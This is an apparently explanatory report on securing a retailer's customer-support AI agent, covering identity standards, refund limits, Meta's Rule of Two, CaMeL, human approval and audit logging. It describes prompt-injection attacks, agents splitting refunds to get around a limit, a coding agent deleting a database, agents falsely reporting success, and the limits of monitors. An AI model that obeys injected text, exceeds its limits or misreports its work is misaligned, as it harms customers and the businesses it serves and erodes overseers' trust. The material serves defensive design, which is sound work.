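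### Customers who send their own agents

A customer may also send their own agent to the retailer, perhaps to return the kettle. If the customer has given the agent their password, the retailer sees an ordinary login. NIST considers such agents harder to identify than a company's own, because the retailer does not control them and may be unable to tell them from people. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is working on credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage.

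The retailer can already offer a safer method by running an MCP server for customers' agents. The customer logs in on the retailer's own page and approves limited access, so the agent never needs the password. The retailer then knows which customer gave permission and can refuse actions that it allows only in person. NIST thinks people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one.

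The retailer still learns little about the software. Under MCP's preferred method, an agent identifies itself with a web address where its publisher has posted a description. This links the agent to a website but does not show that the agent is safe. The protection is weaker when the agent runs on the customer's own computer, because another program there can imitate it.

Identifying agents more fully can also reduce customers' privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying an agent means for the person it acts for. If an agent has one permanent identifier, shops could use it to link a customer's purchases across sites. RFC 8693 recommends including as little personal data in a token as possible, and a token can identify its subject by a pseudonym. To process a return, a retailer needs to know that the agent has the buyer's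 permission, but it has little need to know what else the agent does.

### NIST's project and the IETF drafts

In February 2026, four NIST staff members proposed a project on these problems in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). They suggested using commercial products and existing standards, including OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, to build example systems, and publishing a practical guide to them. They also asked how to identify agents, how to link them to the people they act for, and how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

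The proposal would only partly help the retailer. Its suggested examples are agents that assist employees, handle security or develop software inside a company. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work, so it would not solve the problem of customers' own agents.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a talk by one of its authors. NIST's August post, which draws on them, describes broad agreement among companies and identity vendors that agents need their own identifiers and credentials. The responses differ more on what to build:

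- The security company Pindrop supported the use of existing standards, as Khoury and Cerda wrote in *Pindrop Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*.
- SpruceID (2026), an identity company, proposed giving an identity to the environment in which an agent runs, together with a defined set of capabilities.
- astral100 (2026), in *Re*, accepted the focus on companies but asked NIST to add decentralised identifiers, which do not depend on one central issuer, for agents on open networks.
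- Aegis Labs (2026) wanted a new category of identity for agents, separate from those for people and service accounts.

NIST has not yet published the guide, and a draft project description is still to come. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the US government's new term for AI), offers a summary of the comments and invites further feedback. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out design principles. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens, which cover issuing, verifying and revoking them, as Jadhav (2026) reported in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. The guidelines are not specific to agents, but a deployer can use them now.

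Work on agent identity at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops OAuth, is also at an early stage. Anyone can submit a draft, and a draft has no official standing until the IETF adopts and approves it. OpenAI's guide cites a draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which it described in August 2026 as the work of individuals and not an IETF standard. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to use the actor field from RFC 8693. That version was published in April and was set to expire on 1 November 2026. Flanagan reported that at the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco, agent identity came up in two working groups and in an exploratory session on delegation and tracing agents' actions.

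Developers are releasing features before the draft standards are final. DEV Community's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026) describes an MCP feature, released in June, that lets a company's login system grant an employee access to every approved server at once. The feature relies on a method that NIST still lists among emerging standards, so deployers who adopt such features early may have to change them later.

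### Extend the existing standards or write new ones?

Supporters of existing standards can point out that many companies already run OAuth and know its weaknesses. Tabata argues that the July changes to MCP introduced no new authorisation concepts, only clearer rules for applying old ones. NIST likewise says that shared passwords, permanent keys and excessive access caused trouble for decades before agents existed. A new standard would not help a company that ignores the current ones.

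Aegis Labs responds that identity systems designed for people and service accounts do not fit agents well. A commenter on NIST's post argued that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. Others worried that an agent might change tools or recruit another agent until its work no longer matched the original request, even though every credential along the way was valid.

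These objections describe real limits, but most of them are not specific to identity standards. An employee with permission to issue refunds can also issue a foolish one, and no credential can prove that a kettle was broken. Whichever identity standard the company uses, it needs rules about individual actions to deal with these problems.

The case for new work is stronger where agents cross from one organisation to another. McGuinness argues that the existing standards contain the necessary parts but no consistent way to combine them, so companies invent their own conventions. A courier may then be unable to interpret the retailer's record of who is acting for whom. The proposed remedy still extends OAuth rather than replacing it. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a review of responses to a separate NIST request, found a consensus that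 the agency's digital identity guidelines are likewise the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

Existing standards are sufficient for an agent that serves logged-in customers and uses the retailer's own systems, so the retailer has little reason to wait. It can also offer customers' own agents limited access through OAuth now, but the methods for identifying the agent software are likely to change.

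## What should an agent be allowed to do?

A token can show the payments service that customer 5512 wants a refund and that the support agent is requesting it, but the service still has to decide whether to pay. The retailer needs rules about individual actions to govern that decision, and they must hold even when the model is mistaken or someone has manipulated it.

### Where to enforce a limit

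Suppose the retailer wants to cap refunds at $100. If it writes the limit into the agent's instructions, the model will usually follow it, but a persuasive message may still get a larger refund. A check in the harness is more reliable because it can block the tool call whatever the model produces. However, a second agent, or somebody with a stolen token, could call the payments service directly and bypass the check. If the payments service itself rejects any agent's request above $100, the limit applies however the request arrives.

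OpenAI similarly advises putting controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. It also separates enforced policy from advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews a proposed action and recommends escalation. This model can notice problems that no rule covers, but it can also be wrong, so OpenAI advises against relying on it alone to prevent anything that must not happen automatically.

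When an agent's permission request fails, it looks for another way to finish the task, so a refusal may not stop it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes this behaviour as a feature of agents' design. It is useful when a file is missing, but an agent that reaches a refund limit might split a $150 refund into two of $75, or issue store credit instead. The retailer should therefore limit the total value returned on an order by any method, not just the amount of each refund.

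### One refund request, step by step

A customer writes that the kettle in order 8841 arrived broken, and the model produces the tool call "refund order 8841, $34, damaged". The payments service can check it like this:

| Question | Source of the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking? | Access token | Customer 5512, through the support agent |
| For which order? | Tool call, compared with the order database | 8841, which belongs to customer 5512 |
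| How much? | Tool call, compared with the payment record | $34, the full price, with no earlier refund |
| Under which rule? | Refund policy, written as code | Damaged goods, within 30 days of delivery, up to $100 |
| Is there room under the caps? | Running totals | Yes |
| What happens? | All of the above | Allowed; the money goes back to the card that paid |

The model supplies only the order number, the amount and the reason. Everything else comes from the token and the retailer's records. The tool has no field for a destination account, so an attacker cannot send the money to a different one. The retailer is taking the customer's word that the kettle broke, which is a reasonable risk for $34 but not for $900.

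If order 8841 belonged to somebody else, the service should refuse the request. Escalation to an employee is appropriate when a request may well be genuine but exceeds the agent's authority, for example because it involves a $140 blender or is the customer's third report of a breakage in a month.

The permission should also be specific to the task, like the token for a single order. OpenAI recommends pausing when a legitimate task outgrows its original scope, and prefers temporary extensions of access to permanent ones.

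Rules on what an agent may do need to cover the values in each request as well as the type of action. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which tested limits on delegated authority, counts 14 cases in which the attack used the same type of action as the legitimate task. In one, both changed a scheduled payment. Similarly, a rule that only says "this agent may issue refunds" also permits fraudulent refunds. The rule needs to limit which order the agent can refund, how much it can pay and to whom.

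### Caps on amounts and rates

With no cap on the total, the retailer's possible loss depends on how many refunds the agent can issue before somebody notices. At 20 refunds a minute, undetected for 30 minutes, the loss is:

$100 × 20 × 30 = $60,000

The checks in the table should make this difficult, since an attacker would need hundreds of real orders. But any of those checks could contain a bug, as Meta's comparison of email addresses did. A cap on the total still works when the other checks fail.

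With a cap of $2,000 in any 60-minute period, the agent would reach the limit after 20 refunds, or one minute. The loss over the half hour would be at most $2,000, a thirtieth of the original figure. If the counter instead reset at the start of each clock hour, an attack from 1:45 to 2:15 could take $4,000.

The hourly cap slows the loss but doesn't stop it. If nobody notices for a full day, the retailer could still lose $48,000, compared with $2.88 million without the cap. The retailer could add a daily cap, and either way should alert an employee when the agent reaches a limit. The service also has to reserve the amount of each refund under the cap before paying it. Otherwise, if 20 requests arrive together when there is room for only one more refund, the service could approve all 20.

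The cap delays refunds for some genuine customers, because once the agent has paid out $2,000 in an hour, every other refund that hour has to wait for an employee. An attacker could use up the cap every hour with small claims, so that nobody else gets an automatic refund. A separate cap for each customer makes this harder. The retailer can set the shared cap somewhat above the refund total for its busiest normal hour, and let a named employee, but never the agent, raise it after an event such as a product recall.

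An agent also needs a limit on how many records it can read in a session. A support conversation rarely involves more than a few orders, so an agent that opens 50 is probably doing something wrong.

### Destinations and new functions

An agent that can read customer records should be restricted in where it can send data. The support agent might need to email the address on the customer's account and contact the courier's booking service, and the network can block everything else. Web addresses need particular care because an agent can hide data inside one, as happened in ForcedLeak. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests letting an agent open only web addresses that a trusted source has returned, not ones it has built itself.

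An agent can also gain permissions without anyone at the retailer deciding to grant them. The courier might update its MCP server, which has only reported where parcels are, and add a function that redirects them. If the harness automatically offers the model every function it finds, the agent can immediately redirect parcels. OpenAI advises keeping new write actions switched off until the person responsible for the connection has reviewed them. The reviewer should consider the new function alongside the agent's existing ones, because a tool that reads private records and a tool that sends messages may each be acceptable alone but not in the same agent.

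### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's rule is a simple test for such combinations. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It processes untrusted input.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

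An agent that needs all three should have a person's approval "or another reliable means of validation". The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, which concerns data theft. Meta's version also covers harmful changes, such as an unwanted refund or a deleted record.

In Meta's main example, an assistant reads a spam email containing instructions to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, if it has no access to private data, or if a person has to check each message to a new recipient. An agent's configuration can also change during a session. For instance, it could browse the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal records.

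The retailer's support agent has all three properties. It has to read messages from the public and needs order records to be useful, so the retailer has to control what it changes. For small refunds, the payments service's check is arguably the reliable validation that Meta asks for, because the check is ordinary software and the money can only go back to the original card. An agent that could save a new email address would be much harder to justify, because the retailer can't tell from its records whether the new address belongs to the customer.

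The rule is narrow, as Meta acknowledges. It addresses the worst effects of prompt injection, but not an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted the database even though it would probably have satisfied the rule, because no attacker's text was involved. Meta also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail because a user confirms a warning without reading it.

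### Separating instructions from untrusted data

The Rule of Two assumes that untrusted text can influence anything the agent does afterwards. Some newer designs are meant to prevent this by keeping the text away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison proposed a two-model version in 2023, and Google DeepMind developed it into CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains how CaMeL works.

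Imagine that an employee of the retailer asks an agent to summarise the courier's note on order 8841 and email the summary to the customer. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the note. It writes a short program that fetches the note, has it summarised, looks up the customer's address and sends the email.
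2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the note and stores it where the privileged model cannot see it.
3. The interpreter gives the note to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value, in this case the summary.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The summary carries the labels of the note it came from.
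5. Before the interpreter sends the email, it runs a policy for that tool. The policy examines the values and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

If the note also contains an instruction to send the last hundred orders to an outside address, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only write a strange summary. The program has no step that fetches a hundred orders, and the note cannot add one.

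The labels deal with a subtler attack. If the employee had asked the agent to reply to the address given in the note, the program would be what the employee intended, but the attacker would still choose the recipient. A policy that requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source would block the email.

#### Security results

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines 97 ordinary tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel with planted attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's developers recorded two successful injections. One was an artefact of the scoring, which counted a hotel review quoted word for word as a successful attack. In the other, the user told the agent to pay a bill according to a document that the attacker had changed.

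Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL on the banking tasks, pairing 16 tasks with nine attacks each. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool that the program for the user's task would never call, so separating the models was generally enough to stop the attack. In the other 47, the program already contained the tools that the attacker needed. Some attacks succeeded with the policies switched off, but none did with them on. Refunds are among the harder cases because any program that issues a refund contains the refund tool, so only a rule about the values can distinguish a good refund from a bad one.

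Separation can also fail if the task is too open-ended. When the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions the file contained. With the security policies turned off, this gave the attacker control again.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in teams of agents, using five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when every agent ran it. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, no attacks succeeded against the newer GPT-5.5, and only 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak for GPT-5.5, which is plausible because trained attackers do much better than fixed collections of attacks.

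#### What separation misses

The few attacks that succeeded in that study all crossed from one agent to another. An agent would read a web page safely, then include some of its text in a message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, after which no attacks succeeded. A retailer whose support agent passes complaints to a returns agent would need a similar separation, because protecting each agent individually is not enough.

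CaMeL's tracking of data also has gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a program that changes a variable only if an account balance is below a set amount. If the balance is higher, the variable stays the same and CaMeL does not label it as secret, even though the lack of change reveals that the balance is above that amount. The same researchers built another system, with a computer-checked proof that it tracks data correctly. Attacks succeeded in only two of the 1,296 runs in which it was attacked. Both were again payments that followed an altered document. Labels cannot prevent such payments, because the user did ask the agent to follow the document.

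Policies in CaMeL check one tool call at a time, as Nikolaou and colleagues point out, so they are poorly suited to a rule such as "every ticket the agent opens must be resolved or escalated before it finishes". *CaMeLoT* also checks the whole program before any of it runs.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a further weakness. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model plan in advance for many possible situations, such as a pop-up asking about cookies. Attackers could choose which of the planned steps the agent took, though they could not add new ones. For example, a fake cookie pop-up inside an advertisement led the agent to click through to the attacker's site.

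CaMeL's largest gap for a public-facing agent is that it trusts the user's request. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, criticise this even for agents inside companies and propose screening the request for suspicious phrases, but that is another filter with the usual weaknesses. In the retailer's chat, the user may be the attacker, and CaMeL would turn the attacker's request into a program. The retailer has to rely on delegated tokens to keep that program within the customer's own account, and on the payments service to limit what it can do there. CaMeL is more useful for protecting honest customers from hostile text in gift messages and delivery notes. It would also suit the finance department's email assistant, which works for a trusted employee but reads mail from strangers.

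### When should a person decide?

A person should make the decision when a mistake would be serious, when the retailer could not reverse it, and when ordinary software cannot check the request. Examples include closing an account and erasing its history, and sending a customer's records to somebody who claims to be their lawyer.

Tallam and Miller suggest three levels of control. Reading public or open data needs only a basic check, changes within the user's own workspace need a quick confirmation if untrusted data is involved, and irreversible or external actions need strong approval. These levels are a sensible starting point, but they assume the user is an employee. The retailer should not let a stranger confirm a change to an account merely because the account counts as the user's own workspace.

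Sometimes the retailer can make an action reversible instead of asking a person to approve it. It could wait 48 hours before saving a new email address and send a notice of the change to the old one, much as Railway now delays deletions. The delay would inconvenience some customers, and would not help an owner who has lost access to the old mailbox, but it does not depend on anybody paying attention.

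#### Confirmation by the customer and approval by staff

A customer's confirmation shows that the person in the chat wants the action. It can catch a misunderstood request, but it would not have stopped the impostors at Meta, and a dishonest customer will confirm a fraudulent refund.

An employee's approval shows that the retailer accepts the action. The employee can refuse the customer's request and can consult evidence from outside the conversation, such as the courier's photograph of the parcel. Some actions need both the customer's confirmation and an employee's approval. For example, before cancelling a $900 order that the warehouse has already packed, the retailer might ask the customer to confirm the cancellation and an employee to accept the cost.

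#### What the reviewer must see

A request for approval that shows too little is close to useless. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves people essentially guessing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files, so the user could not make an informed choice.

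OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the action can be undone. For an escalated refund, the employee might see: "Refund $140 to the card ending 2207 for order 8902, a blender. Exceeds the agent's $100 limit. Third damage claim in 30 days. Cannot be reversed once paid."

Ordinary software should write this summary from the retailer's records. If the model wrote it, an attacker who had influenced the model could also influence what the employee read. The approval should apply only to the exact order, amount and card on the screen, so that nobody can change them afterwards.

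The employee may also need to see the agent's earlier actions. An agent might change a customer's phone number in the morning, add a delivery address at noon and request a replacement laptop in the afternoon. Each request looks ordinary, but together they suggest that someone has taken over the account. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that connects the current request to earlier actions and shows their combined effect.

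#### Evidence on habitual approval

People who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. The best recent figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026 when the company replaced most approval prompts in its coding tool with an automated check. Users had been approving 97% of the prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence that they had stopped reading, because most of the commands were probably safe.

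Hyrax reported that human testers in Anthropic's test blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The share that testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since the automated check lets customers use its product for longer without interruption. The testers were also reviewing computer commands, which are harder to read than a refund request, so an employee at the retailer might do considerably better than 13.6%. The decline during a session seems more likely to apply to the retailer's employees too, because it fits what the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said about clicking through familiar prompts, particularly under time pressure.

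These figures suggest that an automated reviewer could screen requests before they reach an employee, and that the employee should see few enough requests to read each one. They do not justify replacing the retailer's hard limits with an automated reviewer. The check in Anthropic's test still missed 116 dangerous commands, and an attacker who can try repeatedly will look for more like them.

An agent can ask for approval less often if it asks about larger decisions. Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual approval prompts. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve single commands by reflex. That may be right, but people might also reject plans more often because a plan contains more to disagree with.

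Designs that track untrusted data can reduce the number of approvals too, because they need a person only when an action breaks a policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, compared several agents on AgentDojo using the older model o3-mini. An ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. FIDES, a Microsoft design related to CaMeL, needed about 19. Kolluri and colleagues reduced the number further by letting the user vouch for a piece of data once. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email instead of ten actions. The user then has to read the whole email carefully, because any hostile instruction in it becomes trusted as well.

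### What do tight limits cost?

An agent that has to stop and ask all the time may be less useful than a web form. Controls that obstruct legitimate work also create a security problem, because employees may turn to tools that nobody supervises, as OpenAI warns. The designs that separate instructions from data have measurable costs:

| Study | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks | 37.5% of tasks completed with policies on, about twice as many with them off |
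| Peters-Gill and colleagues | CaMeL without policies, on a separate set of professional tasks for teams of agents | 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks completed on average, and 13.4 fewer for the two strongest models |
| Foerster and colleagues | A CaMeL-style agent operating a computer screen | At most 57% of the performance of leading models retained |

CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks in its original evaluation, according to Tallam and Miller. But *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). SecureClaw and Progent, a system of permission rules, each completed 59 and let a few attacks through. CaMeL can also be slow, because it uses two models and writes long programs. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than filters and other lightweight defences.

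These results vary so much partly because the models and the policies differ. Stronger models seem to lose less performance, probably because they write better programs, so the loss from separating the models may continue to shrink. The loss from strict policies may not shrink, because even a perfect model cannot pay an invoice without help if the policy forbids paying an amount that came from an untrusted document.

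Kolluri and colleagues accept that secure designs can reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it is with an unprotected agent that can take any action. Few organisations would allow that. When a person had to approve every consequential action, the ordinary agent completed 24% of tasks on its own with o3-mini. FIDES, a secure design, completed 50% on its own, and a version that took the policies into account when planning completed 59%. In a business that already requires approvals, the secure design can therefore do more work without interruption.

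The retailer's support agent should lose much less than these benchmarks suggest. The benchmarks test general assistants that need to combine many tools in ways nobody has planned, whereas most refunds follow a few familiar patterns. Willison has discussed a group of designs that deliberately give up an agent's ability to solve arbitrary tasks in return for security. These designs suit a shop, whose customers have little need for that ability.

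Before launch, the retailer can run its own refunds from last year through the proposed rules and count how many genuine ones the rules would have refused or delayed. After launch, it can adjust the limits based on staff decisions. If employees approve nearly every escalated refund between $100 and $150, the limit may be too low. But they may also be approving requests without reading them, so someone should investigate a sample of those refunds before the retailer raises the limit.

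## What should be recorded, and what can monitoring catch?

An employee investigating a disputed refund has to find out who asked for it, what the agent did and why the payments service allowed it. The chat transcript contains what the customer and the agent wrote, but not the token the harness used, the rule the service applied or the payment itself. The retailer therefore also needs an audit record for each tool call that links the action to the agent, the task and the party who authorised it.

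### One refund as an audit record

OpenAI recommends recording at least who started the task, which agent carried it out, the action and its destination, the policy and any approval, and the result. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of open agent systems, adds the token behind the call and the version of the policy that allowed it. For the $34 kettle refund, the record might look like this:

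| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time and request number | 3 December 2026, 14:22:09; request 70415 | When did this happen, and which entries in other logs belong to it? |
| Requester | Customer 5512, logged in on the website | On whose authority did the agent act? |
| Agent and version | Support agent, release 4.2; model version; instructions, version 31 | Did a change to the agent cause the problem? |
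| Task | Conversation 9926: broken item in order 8841 | Was the action part of what the customer wanted? |
| Tool call and target | Refund order 8841, $34, "damaged"; payments service | What did the agent try to do, and to what? |
| Token | Token 3c81: read and refund order 8841 | Which credential did the agent use? |
| Rule applied | Refund policy, version 12: damaged goods, within 30 days, up to $100; allowed | Why did the service permit it? |
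| Approval | None required | Did a person agree, and to what? |
| Result | $34 paid to the original card; payment reference | Did the money move? |

The version numbers help identify the cause when something goes wrong. Suppose the finance team finds 300 refunds for orders delivered more than 30 days earlier. If all of them went through under version 12 of the policy, the new version probably contains a mistake. If they began under version 11 and involve only six customers, fraud is more likely.

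When an employee approves a refund, the record should include the employee's name and the exact summary they saw on the screen. An investigator can then tell whether the employee was careless or reasonably relied on wrong information.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a system should store authorisation outside the prompt instead of inferring it from the transcript. Anthropic's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* illustrates why inferring it is difficult. Anthropic uses a second model to decide whether to block each action its coding agent attempts. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, this model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the second model treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history.

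### What each log shows

The harness, the access gateway and the payments service would each keep a log. The harness log contains the messages, the tool calls and the results returned to the model, so it is the best source on what led to a refund. The access gateway, a program that checks tool calls on their way to other systems, logs what the agent requested, under whose authority, and whether the gateway allowed the request. The payments service's log shows whether money moved. OpenAI also recommends collecting logs from the machine that runs the agent, which can show the state of the software at the time.

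Differences between these logs are useful evidence. If the gateway log contains a refund request but the payments log contains no payment, something blocked the request or it failed. If there is a payment but no request at the gateway, somebody reached the payments service another way, perhaps with a stolen token. The retailer needs the same request number in every log to make these comparisons, because matching entries by time is guesswork when an agent issues 20 refunds a minute. The number also helps responders find the token they need to cancel.

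The orders service should log reads as well as changes. Otherwise, the retailer will not be able to tell which customers' addresses a stranger saw.

### The agent's account of itself

An agent's statement that it has issued a refund is weak evidence that it did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success after failing a task, and tested whether other models could spot these false reports. It scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false report a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen accurate one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, no model scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification.

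Those reviewers were older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, and newer ones may do better. But some of the failures can be detected without a model. On a second benchmark in the study, GPT-4o scored only 0.537, even with a checklist explaining that an agent that has only read data cannot have completed a task that requires changing it. A simple program can check whether an agent has only read data, and the retailer can catch a falsely reported refund by looking for the payment.

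An agent's account of its reasons, such as the "confession" at PocketOS, is weaker still, because it may not reflect what led to the action. It can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic removes the agent's messages before a second model reviews an action, so that they cannot sway the reviewer towards a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because they may contain injected instructions. When Anthropic left both in, the reviewer did worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

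The retailer should still keep any reasoning the model produces, because it can give an investigator a lead. A note that "the courier has confirmed the loss" does not prove that the courier did so, but an investigator who reads it knows to check the courier's records.

### Protecting the records

An attacker who controls an agent may try to erase the evidence. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, keep their logs in a separate environment where agents can add entries but cannot read or change old ones. The retailer should also deny the agent's administrators permission to delete entries, since an insider may have as much reason as an outside attacker to erase evidence.

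*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also recommends linking the records in a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data, and each record includes the hash of the one before it. If somebody changes the refund in record 500 from $340 to $34, the hash of record 500 changes and no longer matches the copy in record 501. An attacker with full control of the log could recalculate every later hash, so the retailer should regularly send the latest hash to an outside service, where the attacker cannot alter it.

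A hash chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since the harness wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the harness recorded every action, which is another reason to compare the logs. There is also little evidence on how useful such records are in practice. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), which presents a working prototype, calls for field experiments on whether audit trails change what people do.

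### The OpenTelemetry format

If the harness, gateway and payments service come from different vendors, they will probably name the same fields differently. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, is developing a common format for agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans (timed records of single operations) for creating an agent, calling it, running a workflow and executing a tool. Documentation from Axiom, a logging company, lists standard fields for the agent's name, the agent's identifier and the conversation. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that version 1.39 added conventions for MCP and that version 1.41 made the tool's name required in each tool span.

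OpenTelemetry's agent conventions still had the status "Development" in April 2026 and have since moved to a separate repository. A retailer that adopts them now should record which version it uses, because field names may change. It should also check that its software captures the rule applied and the approval, and add its own fields if it doesn't.

### Privacy and retention

A complete log is itself a security risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that it may contain the whole task, the model's reasoning, personal data from other systems and details of access tokens, which makes it a target for attackers. Customers also volunteer information in chats that the retailer didn't request, such as a medical reason for returning a mattress. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need and to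 keep it no longer than necessary.

Removing that content makes attacks harder to detect. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers to recognise attacks in the records of agents' sessions. One type of classifier had an AUROC of 0.64 when given only metadata, such as which tools the agent called and how long the responses were, and 0.917 when given the text of the calls and responses instead.

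The retailer can reduce this conflict by running its detectors on the full text soon after each conversation, deleting the text after a few months and keeping the structured audit record for longer. The structured record would still contain personal data, such as a customer number, so it also needs a time limit. The text should be stored separately, with only a reference to it in the hash chain, because deleting text from the chain would break the chain.

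With a very short retention period, a company could delete evidence of an attack before discovering it. Meta took 44 days to discover the attacks on its account recovery tool. A company that took as long but deleted its records after 30 days would have lost the first two weeks of evidence.

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs from high-risk systems, which are those it treats as a serious risk to people's safety or rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can override this. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, have the same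 six-month minimum under Article 19, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces.

These duties have not started yet. Under a July 2026 amendment published on EUR-Lex, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The rules will apply to a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

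The retailer's support agent is probably not high-risk, so the retailer can choose how long to keep its logs, within the limits of data protection law. An agent that decided which customers could pay in instalments might be high-risk, because those decisions could amount to credit scoring.

### Rules, anomaly detection and a second model

A retailer can use fixed rules, statistics or a second model to look for harmful conversations. A fixed rule might flag any conversation in which the agent opens more than ten orders. Rules take little computing power and give the same answer every time. They can also cover sequences, such as reading sensitive data and then sending a message outside the company. But they catch only what somebody anticipated. *AgentTrust* (June 2026) tested rules mainly on attacks that depend on what an action means rather than on a recognisable pattern. The rules were right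 48.1% of the time, while four model reviewers were right between 83.6% and 85.2%.

Anomaly detection learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. It works well for changes in quantity, such as a sudden tripling of refunds to new customers, but is much worse at judging a single conversation. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) found that standard methods are fast but miss differences in meaning between agents' steps.

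Zavrak's classifiers had an easier job than an anomaly detector because they learned from labelled attacks. Even so, one of them caught only 36.8% of attacks that changed only a tool's input, compared with 86.9% of those that also changed the tool's response. Swapping an order number changes only the input, so statistical monitoring cannot replace a check that the order belongs to the customer. Zavrak also found that the metadata classifier's score rose from 0.64 to 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, so a deployer should ask vendors whether they tested on tasks that were not used in training.

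A second model can consider an action in context and notice, for example, that a customer's story contradicts an earlier message. It is slower and more expensive than a rule, and it makes its own mistakes. These are the main recent results:

| Study | Method | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak | Best trained classifier, with content; whole sessions | 92.7% | 7.1% |
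| Zhang and colleagues | Model reviews every action; whole runs | 81.5% | 11.8% |
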